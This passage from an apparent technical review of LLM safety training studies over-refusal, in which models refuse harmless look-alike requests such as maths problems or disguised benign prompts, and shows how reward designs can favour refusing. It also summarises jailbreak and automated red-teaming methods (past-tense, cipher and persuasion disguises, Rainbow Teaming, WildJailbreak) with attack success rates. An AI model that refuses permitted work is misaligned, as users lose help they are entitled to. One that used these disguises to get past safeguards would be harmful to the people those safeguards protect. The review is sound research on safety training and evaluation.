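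Real models aren't that certain about later tokens. On 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave much higher probabilities to later tokens than to the first few. The researchers treat values around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, because many wordings would work. But a token at 0.5 still gets a push of 0.5, so the theorem explains why training changes the first few tokens more than later ones better than it explains why later tokens change so little.

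Two years after the original finding, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described safety training in current models as shallow. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models and settings but doesn't establish that safety as a whole is merely a filter added at the end.

### Whether the model loses track of the harm

When a model starts a response cooperatively and then keeps complying, it may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful but not refuse.

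In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. At the end of the user's request, the probe distinguished 100 harmful requests from 100 ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy. When the researchers made the answer begin with an agreeable phrase, the same probe's accuracy dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing. They conclude that the style of the answer overwrites the signal of harmful intent.

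However, a probe trained at one position can fail at another even when the information is still present, because it has moved or changed form. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through an answer. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless answers, and the separation became clearer as the answers grew longer. The tokens of the answer itself gave a much weaker signal.

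The second result is hard to explain as forgetting, because the request is still in the model's context and the model can assess it again when something prompts it to. The signal seems to fade at the positions where the model is choosing its next words. That is still a safety problem, but it is easier to repair than missing knowledge.

### Words that trigger refusals

A model can also take a shortcut when it reads the request. Kim and Kim's experiments linked false refusals to single words such as "steal". A model that relies on such a word can also miss attacks, because a disguised request for theft instructions may not contain it.

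Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how far such cues extend. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of harmful training requests and keep as much of the rest as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them, which means little because the training data contained no other responses. But when the SFT data also included harmless examples, and the harmful ones made up 20% of the weight in the loss, the model still refused 71%.

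The researchers then reworded the remainders in steps to make them less and less like the training requests, and refusals fell from 71% to 45%. In a Llama 2 model, internal activations for the remainders were closer to those for harmless questions it refused than to those for harmless questions it answered. The model had apparently associated refusal with the whole request, including harmless parts such as filing cabinets and the phrase "explain the steps".

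Resemblance can't be the full explanation. After one SFT run that used about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless data, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which have nothing to do with burglary. Replacing the general instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the remainders reduced this to 1%. Some of the original failure was general over-refusal, and the choice of harmless data had a large effect on it. The study measured both rates by searching for typical refusal phrases, so it would miss a refusal in unusual wording.

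Reinforcement learning can also teach models these shortcuts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, trained reasoning models with SFT and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 1.7% of harmless prompts across three test sets. It refused 48.7% after SFT and 74.3% after GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model refused 45% after SFT and 42% after GRPO. The two methods used different harmful prompts, so the results don't show which method is worse, but they do show that a reward alone doesn't prevent the problem.

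The same models also relied on formatting. Chat systems wrap each user message in a standard set of markers. The 7-billion-parameter SFT model resisted 99% of harmful prompts from StrongREJECT with these markers, but only 78% of the same prompts without them. For the GRPO model, the share fell from 100% to 93%.

Liu, Sun and colleagues followed one RL run step by step. Dependence on the markers grew over the first 40 steps. From then until about step 100, it shrank while false refusals kept rising. By step 100, almost every answer earned nearly the full reward, so training had little left to correct. They interpret this as a move from one shortcut to another. The curves are consistent with that interpretation, but a single run isn't enough to establish what the model was using.

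### Knowledge that the model doesn't use reliably

If refusal training left a model unable to recognize disguised harmful requests, it should give harmful answers to them no matter how many times it is asked. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*.

Researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on 5,000 plainly worded harmful instructions with refusals and 30,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. The tests included 200 direct harmful requests and four types of attack that were not in the training data. The first type used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that people had shared online. The second pretended that the conversation was in cipher, the third recast the request as a question about the past, and the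 fourth used persuasion and invented scenarios.

In the usual test, the model writes one answer per prompt and always picks the most probable next token. The researchers also used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers with some randomness and only the best one counts, so an attack succeeds only if that answer is harmful. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers, and the table gives the ASR in percent.

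| Type of request | 8B, one answer | 8B, best of 8 | 8B, best of 64 | 70B, one answer | 70B, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shared jailbreaks | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5 | 70 | 13 |
| Pretended cipher | 58 | 34 | 16.5 | 94.5 | 35 |
| Past tense | 50 | 32 | 20 | 40 | 17 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 64 | 32 | 72 | 14 |

When they gave one answer per request, both models were nearly perfect on direct requests and poor on everything else. Across the four unfamiliar attacks, the 8B model's average attack success rate was 61% with one answer and 18% with the best of 64. Wang, Qin and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs to handle these attacks, but refusal training doesn't get it to use that knowledge consistently.

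The conclusion is reasonable, but the test is easy to pass. If a model gives a safe answer with probability $s$ each time, independently, all $N$ answers are harmful with probability $(1-s)^N$. A model that refuses only one time in 20 would have an ASR of 95% with one random answer and under 4% with the best of 64. So a low best-of-64 figure shows that the model can produce safe answers, as RL requires, but not that it does so often or that it understood the request each time it did. An off-topic answer could also count as safe.

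A high refusal rate offers much less protection when an attacker can sample many answers. A model that refuses 95% of the time has a 96% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 64 tries. Qi and colleagues point to the same weakness, since random sampling will sometimes produce an answer without the usual refusal opening.

To see what the model had learned, the researchers plotted its internal activations. Direct harmful requests formed a group well apart from ordinary ones, while the disguised attacks overlapped with the ordinary requests. They connect this with a standard bound from work on learning across different kinds of data:

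$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{train}}+d(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}})+\lambda$$

The error on unfamiliar requests is at most the error on familiar ones, plus the distance $d$ between the two groups in the model's internal representation, plus a constant $\lambda$ that no training of this model can remove. Adding plain examples reduces the error on familiar requests but may not reduce $d$. In the single-answer tests, the 8B model trained on 5,000 refusals did worse on three of the four attacks than one trained on 800. The plots show only a few of the many dimensions in which the model could represent harm, so they don't disprove the claim that it can recognize these requests as harmful, even though they seem to contradict it.

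The most informative experiment used SFT again, with the same harmful prompts but different answers. GPT-4o wrote answers that reasoned about each request, judged whether that reasoning was safe and then refused. With one answer per prompt, the 8B model's ASR fell from 45.5% to 4% on shared jailbreaks, from 58% to 0% on the pretended cipher, from 50% to 17% on the past tense and from 92% to 44% on persuasion. The added training data contained no disguised requests, so missing coverage can't have been the only reason for the original failures. Learning by copying can't have been the only reason either, because the improved model also learned that way.

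Training a model to reason was not enough by itself. In a smaller version of the experiment, shared jailbreaks succeeded 30% of the time against a model that had learned to reason but not to check itself, compared with 31.5% after ordinary refusal training. Adding self-assessment cut the success rate to 11%, and requiring the final answer to follow from the assessment cut it to 4.5%. In one case without that requirement, the model gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and then wrote the harmful answer. This fits the work summarised in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which finds that models can represent harm separately from refusal, and that recognising a harmful request is distinct from carrying out the refusal.

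Wang, Qin and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the improvement may have come with more false refusals. Their model also remained weak against an attacker that adapts. When a second language model kept rewriting each request, with up to 60 attempts, the 8B model's attack success rate was 96% after ordinary refusal training and 68% after training with reasoning. Adding an instruction to stay alert to harm even in imaginary situations lowered the rate to 14% for the model trained with reasoning, but the rate for the model with ordinary refusal training stayed at 96%. However, the researchers wrote that instruction after seeing which attacks had worked, and an attacker could look for others.

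## Collecting adversarial prompts and harmless look-alikes

Refusals may fail on disguised requests partly because the training set contains none. Developers can add some, along with harmless requests in the same disguises, and keep using supervised fine-tuning. Experiments suggest that changing only the prompts in this way greatly reduces the attack success rate, but the harmless prompts need as much care as the harmful ones.

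### Where the prompts come from

Developers can hire people to write attacks. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes this as costly and hard to scale, and warns that long sessions can distress the writers. The argument for hiring people anyway is that they think of attacks software doesn't. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) notes that researchers see limited creativity and coverage in automated attacks. But hired attackers can also be repetitive, as they were in Anthropic's 2022 collection.

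Collecting prompts from chat logs takes less work, because users have already written the attacks. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for prompts that an automatic filter had flagged. They kept about 16,850 that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these themselves and listed 35 tactics for disguising harmful requests, then had GPT-4 look for these and new tactics in the rest. Grouping similar tactics left 5,688 distinct ones, though this number depends on how similar two tactics must be to count as one. They can form about 16 million pairs, compared with 595 in the invented example above.

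The harvested prompts used 6.3 tactics each on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample of the Anthropic attacks. Some of that gap comes from selection, since the researchers kept only harvested prompts that had worked. The disguises are still realistic, because nobody had asked these users to break the system. The finished training prompts are less realistic, because a language model produces them by rewriting a plain harmful request with several harvested tactics.

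Automated search can find adversarial prompts without human-written attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for one strong prompt for each cell of a grid that crosses ten categories of harm with ten styles of attack. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from the grid to fit another cell. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that led to the more harmful answer stays. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B.

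The search needs a filter to keep its prompts varied. Samvelyan and colleagues discarded a rewritten prompt if it shared too many word sequences with its parent, which removed about 24% of the rewrites. Without this filter, the ASR rose to 99%, but the search reused the same successful prompts across cells. The unfiltered prompts were much more repetitive: a standard compression program shrank their text to about a sixth of its size, compared with about a third for the filtered prompts.

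This kind of search takes a lot of computation, and people still have to choose the categories. *RainbowPlus* (2025) notes that keeping only one prompt per cell limits variety. The prompts can also be unrealistic because, as *PersonaTeaming* points out, such searches spread them over topics and styles without considering who would send them. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), which trains attackers by RL, observes that earlier automated methods usually achieved either variety or effectiveness, but not both.

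Samvelyan and colleagues also used their prompts for training. They ran the search 15 times, fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on refusals of 1,200 of the resulting prompts, and tested it on the other 300. The attack success rate (ASR) on those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a fresh search against the retrained model reached an ASR of 39%. The 39% figure better indicates how the model would do against someone still looking for gaps, because the 300 test prompts came from the same searches against the old model. The training data contained no harmless prompts, and the main results don't include a false refusal rate.

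Prompts that defeat one model may be easy for another to resist. Prompts found by attacking Mistral 7B worked 96% of the time on that model, 10% on Llama 3 8B and 1% on Llama 2-chat 7B. A large general collection may therefore contain many prompts that are of little use for training a particular model.

### Four types of prompt

Jiang and colleagues used their tactics to build WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. It has four types:

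- 50,050 plain harmful prompts, like the request for help with stealing wallets
- 50,050 plain look-alikes, like the traveller's question about pickpockets
- 82,728 disguised harmful prompts, made by rewriting the plain harmful ones with two to seven tactics
- 78,706 disguised look-alikes, which treat harmless requests the same way, so that the traveller's question might arrive inside a piece of role play

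GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. A disguised harmful prompt gets the refusal written for its plain version, so the model being trained learns to give the same answer whether or not the request is disguised.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 ordinary examples and different parts of WildJailbreak to see what each type contributes. The full mix used 50,000 examples of each type. The table's first three columns show the ASR in percent on plain harmful requests from HarmBench, disguised ones from WildJailbreak's test set, and jailbreaks that people had shared online. The last two show the percentage of harmless prompts that the models refused. The plain harmless prompts come from XSTest.

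| Safety data added | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Shared jailbreaks | Plain look-alikes refused | Disguised look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Both plain types | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Both disguised types | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Both harmful types | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
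| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

A model trained only on plain prompts became very safe on plain requests but still complied with 57.5% of disguised ones. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from the kind of training examples and not just their number. Plain prompts are still needed, because a model trained only on the two disguised types complied with 20.8% of plain harmful requests. It may have partly learned to recognise the disguises instead of the harmful requests behind them.

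Without the harmless prompts, the model refused more than half of the disguised look-alikes. Its refusal rate on plain look-alikes rose only from 8.8% to 10%, so a developer who tested with XSTest alone would have missed the problem.

The harmless prompts also made the model safer against jailbreaks from other sources. The attack success rate on shared jailbreaks was 14% with them and 36.7% without them. A model trained only on disguised harmful prompts may learn to refuse by recognising the style of WildJailbreak's prompts, which doesn't help with jailbreaks in another style. Adding disguised harmless prompts may force it to pay attention to what the user is asking for, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

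The 1.7% figure probably makes the model look better than it is, since the test disguises came from the same pool of tactics as the training ones. The 14% figure is a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. Training on 2,000 WildJailbreak examples helped a lot, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary ones, to get a combined score for safe handling above 95%.

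Adding older public safety data instead of WildJailbreak left the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests at 66%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the answers in those datasets were better than the alternatives they were paired with, but not good enough for a model to imitate. Bianchi and colleagues also had trouble with the replies in Anthropic's collection, which is consistent with this explanation.

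*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, later included 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts in its full training mix, along with about 61,000 from two other safety sets. Without any of the safety data, the 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score after SFT fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most of its other skills stayed about the same.

A much smaller intervention also lowered the attack success rate (ASR). In *Command-V*, Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained adapters, small added modules that adjust a model's internal activations, on 10,000 disguised WildJailbreak prompts, both harmful and harmless. The adapters added less than 0.04% to the number of parameters and were trained without RL. On 2,000 disguised test prompts, the ASR of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 31.3% to 12.2%. Its refusals of disguised harmless prompts, counted by hand, rose from 3.2% to 8.6%.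 The ASR of the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell less, from 36.9% to 28.6%.

Both models had already been through safety training, so the result supports the idea that a wider range of prompts helps even when the model only copies. It is weaker evidence than the ablations because Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't report results for an adapter trained on plain prompts, and the test prompts came from the same dataset. The smaller model's ASR also fell to 5.7% partway through training and then rose again, so the result depends a good deal on when training stops.

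### Training on the model's own failures

A developer can also let the model pick out the useful prompts by failing on them. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had the target model answer each one 64 times. Three judge models labelled every answer, and the majority decided. A prompt's difficulty is its harmful rate:

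$$\mathrm{hr}(p)=\frac{\text{harmful answers to prompt } p}{64}$$

They kept prompts that drew harmful answers at a rate above 0 and below 1, because training requires both harmful answers to correct and safe answers to copy. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,388 prompts were usable, while 2,607 never drew a harmful answer and 5 always did. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had 2,488 usable prompts.

The training answer for each prompt was chosen at random from the model's own safe answers, so no person or stronger model had to write any refusals. This relies on the earlier finding that a model that usually fails on a disguised request will often handle it safely in one of 64 tries. The method is still SFT because the researchers collected the answers once, before training, and the model then copied them.

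This method makes prompts easy to collect, but it takes a lot of computation. Each model wrote 320,000 answers, and the three judges made 960,000 judgments on them. Because the method only selects existing prompts, they are only as varied and realistic as the collection they come from.

Gupta and colleagues compared training on the hardest half of the usable prompts with training on a random half. For the 8B model, the cut-off for the hardest half was a harmful rate of only about 9%. Many of the remaining prompts had drawn just one harmful answer in 64 tries, partly by luck. A prompt with a true harmful rate of 1% has a 47% chance of drawing at least one harmful answer in 64 tries.

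They also trained mixed versions on the same harmful prompts, alternating one to one with disguised harmless look-alikes that were paired with the model's own helpful answers. The controls received the same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set that succeeded, and the percentage of disguised look-alikes in that set that the model refused.

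| Training prompts | 8B: ASR | 8B: look-alikes refused | 3B: ASR | 3B: look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Control for the mixed sets | 13.6 | 30.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
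| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

Training on harmful prompts alone almost eliminated successful attacks, but the models then refused most harmless requests that looked like attacks, and many ordinary requests too. Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36% for the 8B model, and from 5.1% to between 44% and 55% for the 3B model. Training a model on its own answers therefore didn't prevent it from learning a shortcut.

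The controls show that fine-tuning alone caused only a small part of this. They also make the 3B model's safety result harder to interpret, because its attack success rate fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after training on ordinary prompts unrelated to attacks.

Mixing in the look-alikes raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points but recovered much of the lost helpfulness. Across two test sets of disguised look-alikes, the 8B model's refusals fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, and the 3B model's from 90–94% to 52–72%. That is a good trade, though both models still refused far more often than they did at the start. A model trained on WildJailbreak's full mix refused only 1.6% of disguised look-alikes, but that mix included 50,000 of them instead of about 1,200, and training started from a base model that had no refusal habits.

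The safety gain from the mixed sets was less clear on attacks from another dataset, WildGuardMix. The 8B model's ASR was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half plus look-alikes, and 4.4% after training on the random half plus look-alikes. The 3B model's ASR fell from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and to 3.8% with the random half.

With look-alikes mixed in, training on the hardest half of the prompts gave both models an ASR about 3 points lower than training on a random half, but 11 to 19 points more false refusals on disguised look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a broader range of harmful prompts may help the model learn finer distinctions, while the hardest ones push it toward refusing anything that looks like an attack. Either way, choosing harder prompts seems to trade false refusals against safety more than it improves both.

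The training used a single random seed and only Llama models, so the smaller differences may be noise. The judges that chose the safe training answers also scored the final models, which could hide any mistakes the judges make consistently. The absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. Before any extra training, the same 3B model had an attack success rate on WildJailbreak of 20.1% by majority vote of three judges, but 31.3% in the adapter experiment, which used one judge. It refused 14.3% of the disguised look-alikes according to a classifier and 3.2% according to people.

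### How closely the look-alikes should match

Gupta and colleagues used disguised look-alikes because ordinary harmless prompts don't resemble the requests that models wrongly refuse. Xue and colleagues measured how close the resemblance should be. They ran SFT on a Llama 3 model with either 248 matched prompts, built from the harmful training requests, or general instructions. The model refused 56% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts after training with the matched prompts and 96% after training with general instructions. The ASR on SORRY-Bench, a set of plain harmful requests, was 8% with the matched prompts and 1.4% with general instructions.

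Replacing the matched prompts with looser rewrites raised refusals on a set of everyday user questions from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell to around 4%. The same trade-off appeared in RL training, where matched prompts cut refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts from 67% to 18% but raised the SORRY-Bench ASR from 8% to 25%. Some of that rise may be refusals in unusual wording, which the study's phrase search misses.

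Changing the ratio of harmless to harmful prompts can produce similar shifts, so anyone comparing two sources of adversarial prompts needs to keep it constant. Otherwise, one source could look safer simply because it came with fewer harmless prompts. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses two harmless prompts for every harmful one throughout, and also draws all refusals from the same 20 sentences.

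### Checking the data

A set of 10,000 prompts that share an opening has much less variety than its size suggests. When building WildJailbreak, Jiang and colleagues removed prompts that shared too many word sequences and thinned out common openings in the disguised harmful prompts. Comparing how often phrases occur in the harmful and harmless halves is also useful. "Imagine you are" occurs 6,668 times in WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts and 11,588 times in its slightly smaller set of disguised look-alikes, so a model could learn to treat the phrase as a weak sign that a request is harmless.

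If a harmful request is mislabelled as harmless, it is paired with a helpful answer that the model learns to copy. Jiang and colleagues filtered prompts with a classifier that agreed with human labels on 90% of plain prompts but only 81% of disguised ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 look-alikes are actually harmful, and the classifier is wrong 19% of the time on harmful and harmless prompts alike. Filtering would keep 729 harmless prompts and 19 harmful ones, which reduces the harmful share from 10% to about 2.5% but discards 171 harmless prompts. For their harmless test set, the researchers required at least three people to agree that each prompt was harmless.

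Gupta and colleagues checked only that the model answered their look-alikes. This check doesn't catch harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless, because such a prompt passes exactly when the model complies with it.

**Leakage into test sets.** A model may do well on a test because it trained on the same prompts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, overlapped with its safety training data, 185 of them word for word. For AdvBench, the figure was 2 of 520. The usual check looks for shared runs of eight words or tokens. *Tulu 3* counts a test prompt as leaked if such runs cover more than half of it and all come from the same training prompt. Under this rule, its developers removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak for overlap with safety tests and 5.4% of the real conversations they took from WildChat.

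This check misses paraphrased or translated prompts, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), whose safety classifier's training data overlapped with 27.1% of one test set, gives the same warning about translations and altered spellings. The *Tulu 3* developers tried comparing meanings instead of words, but had trouble telling a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar topic. Disguised prompts make this worse, since a disguise is a kind of paraphrase. It is better to compare the plain requests before disguising them. Jiang and colleagues built their disguised harmful test prompts from HarmBench requests that didn't overlap with the ones behind their training prompts.

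**Rewrites that lose the harmful intent.** When a language model rewrites a request for theft instructions as fiction, it may produce a request for a harmless detective story. Training a model to refuse that prompt teaches it to refuse fiction. Jiang and colleagues used one filter to remove rewrites that had drifted off topic and another to remove those that were no longer harmful. In a test on the chat model Vicuna-7B, using both filters cut the average number of attempts per successful attack from 3.6 to 2.5, which suggests that many of the unfiltered rewrites no longer asked for anything harmful.

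## Writing a reward for safe handling

To use adversarial prompts and harmless look-alikes in reinforcement learning (RL), developers need a rule for scoring the model's responses. The simplest rules reward the model for avoiding harmful content and for refusing only harmful requests. These rules discourage the model from refusing everything, but they don't reward a safe answer for helping the user. Rewarding that help seems to produce more useful answers, but it requires finer judgments, which are easier to get wrong.

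### The two-part reward

A judge model usually scores the answers, because RL produces too many for people to read. Self-RedTeam, the self-play method from Liu and colleagues, uses WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, as its judge. WildGuard gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same reward with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard.

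The reward has two parts. The model gains points for a safe answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The two parts can have different sizes, but setting both to one point keeps the arithmetic simple. For the requests about wallets, the totals are:

| Request | Answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
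|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to steal wallets | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| How to steal wallets | Theft instructions | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| How to steal wallets | Advice on keeping a bag secure, with no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| How to avoid pickpockets | Proper answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| How to avoid pickpockets | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a share $p$ of the training prompts is harmful, and that complying with a harmful request always produces a harmful answer. The average rewards are then:

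$$\text{always refuse: } 2p \qquad \text{always comply: } -2p+2(1-p)=2-4p \qquad \text{tell them apart: } 2$$

Refusing everything earns more than complying with everything when $2p > 2-4p$, or when more than a third of the prompts are harmful. Liu et al. and Wen et al. both train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With that mix, refusing everything earns an average reward of 1, complying with everything earns 0, and refusing only the harmful prompts earns 2.

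The same threshold applies to a single request that the model can't classify with confidence. If there is a 40% chance that the request is harmful, refusing earns 0.8 on average and complying earns 0.4. The reward itself therefore encourages false refusals on look-alikes, because refusing earns more even for some requests that are probably harmless.

Changing the weights moves the threshold, but only so far. If the harm part is worth $a$ points and the refusal part $b$ points, refusing beats complying when

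$$p>\frac{b}{a+2b}$$

The threshold falls from a third to a fifth when the harm part is three times as large as the refusal part, and rises toward a limit of one half as the refusal part becomes much larger than the harm part.

The training algorithm also affects the threshold for refusing. GRPO, which Wen and colleagues use, divides the rewards for the answers to each prompt by their spread. The rewards for refusing and complying differ by 4 points on a harmful request and by 2 on a harmless one, but this division removes the difference in scale and moves the effective threshold to about one half.

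### Where the labels come from

In both methods, an attacker model rewrites each training request before the defender sees it, so researchers must choose whether the "harmful" label applies to the original or the rewritten version. Liu and colleagues have the judge label the rewritten request. If the judge mislabels a disguised harmless request as harmful, refusing it earns 2 and answering it properly earns 0, so the defender learns to refuse similar harmless requests.

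Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the label of the original request, but then the model earns 2 for refusing and 0 for a proper answer even if the attacker's rewrite has lost the harmful intent.

Wen and colleagues also count answers that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as harmful. This strict standard could discourage legitimate answers on sensitive topics. If a description of what pickpockets do received that label, it would get −1 for harm and +1 for answering a harmless request, for a total of 0, the same as refusing the traveller.

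The two-part reward also teaches refusal rather than safe handling in general. A harmless redirection of the theft request, such as advice on bag security, earns 0 if the judge doesn't count it as a refusal, while a flat refusal earns 2. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because the redirection always earns $2b$ less than the refusal. A model can still refuse explicitly and then offer advice, which is close to what *ALTSTEER* aims for, but the advice earns nothing extra.

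### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI had already built a more detailed reward in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wanted to specify how a model should refuse as well as when, and found human rankings a clumsy way to do it. In one experiment, people ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

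When Mu and colleagues trained a model on human rankings of answers to safety prompts, the first version refused every harmless request in their evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the ranking data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The resulting reward model scored unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training data. They fixed the problem by adding a badly ranked refusal for every harmless prompt.

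Their alternative splits a written policy into short statements about the answer, such as that it contains an apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{help}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is a feature of the answer, usually the probability of one statement, and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality, such as a good refusal, a judgmental refusal and an answer with forbidden content. Whenever answer $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

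$$\max\big(0,\;1+r(x,y_b)-r(x,y_a)\big)$$

This quantity is zero only when the better answer leads by at least one point. Each type of response has only about 20 features, so fitting the weights takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. People had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the scoring language model's instructions.

The policy can also specify different kinds of refusal. Requests for criminal advice should get a short apology and a refusal, while requests about self-harm should get a reply that acknowledges the user's distress before declining to give methods.

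Mu and colleagues had people judge answers from three models. The one trained only for helpfulness avoided unsafe content in 93.6% of its answers and wrongly refused 1.9% of harmless requests. With the corrected human rankings, the figures were 100% and 15.3%, and with rule-based rewards they were 97.3% and 3.0%. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, automatic scoring found unsafe content in 0.2% of the answers from the model trained on human rankings and 4.0% of those from the rule-based one. Compared with human rankings, rule-based rewards therefore prevented most of the false refusals but made the model somewhat less safe.

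When the researchers varied the ratio of requests to refuse and requests to answer during RL, the model moved between better safety and fewer false refusals, as the arithmetic for the two-part reward would suggest. The smallest model they tried as a judge labelled 44% of the statements correctly, compared with 94% for the largest. Models trained with larger judges made fewer false refusals, while safety stayed about the same.

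### Rewarding safe and useful answers

A harmful topic doesn't always require a refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how o3, a model trained to refuse, fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. When the same question was worded a little less neutrally, o3 refused. The information requested was the same, so at most one response was right.

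The safe-completion method first changes the written policy. The new policy is based on whether an answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not detailed instructions. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a limited answer without practical detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the RL stage, one model scores safety and another scores helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

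$$r = s \times h$$

The safety score $s$ is lower for more severe violations and reaches 0 for serious ones. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it refuses but serves the user's wider interests by clearly explaining why and offering relevant alternatives.

For the theft request, suppose a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0.1. Advice on bag security might score 1 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.5. Full theft instructions score 0 for safety, so their reward is 0 however well they are written. Multiplying the scores therefore favours redirection, which the two-part rule penalises.

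Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores can give a mild violation a higher reward than a fully safe answer. An answer that scores 0.7 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets 0.63, which is more than the advice on bag security gets. A safe answer that scores zero for helpfulness gets the same reward as a dangerous one, so the method depends on the helpfulness model scoring good refusals above zero.

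OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, keeping the rest of the training the same. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illegal or harmful behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model's answers received the worst safety rating a third less often.

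This is good evidence for the whole method but not for the reward alone, because the two versions also had different supervised fine-tuning. The automatic results are a little less convincing. Helpfulness on openly malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but much of that gain follows from how the scale defines helpfulness, since a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice gets the next one up.

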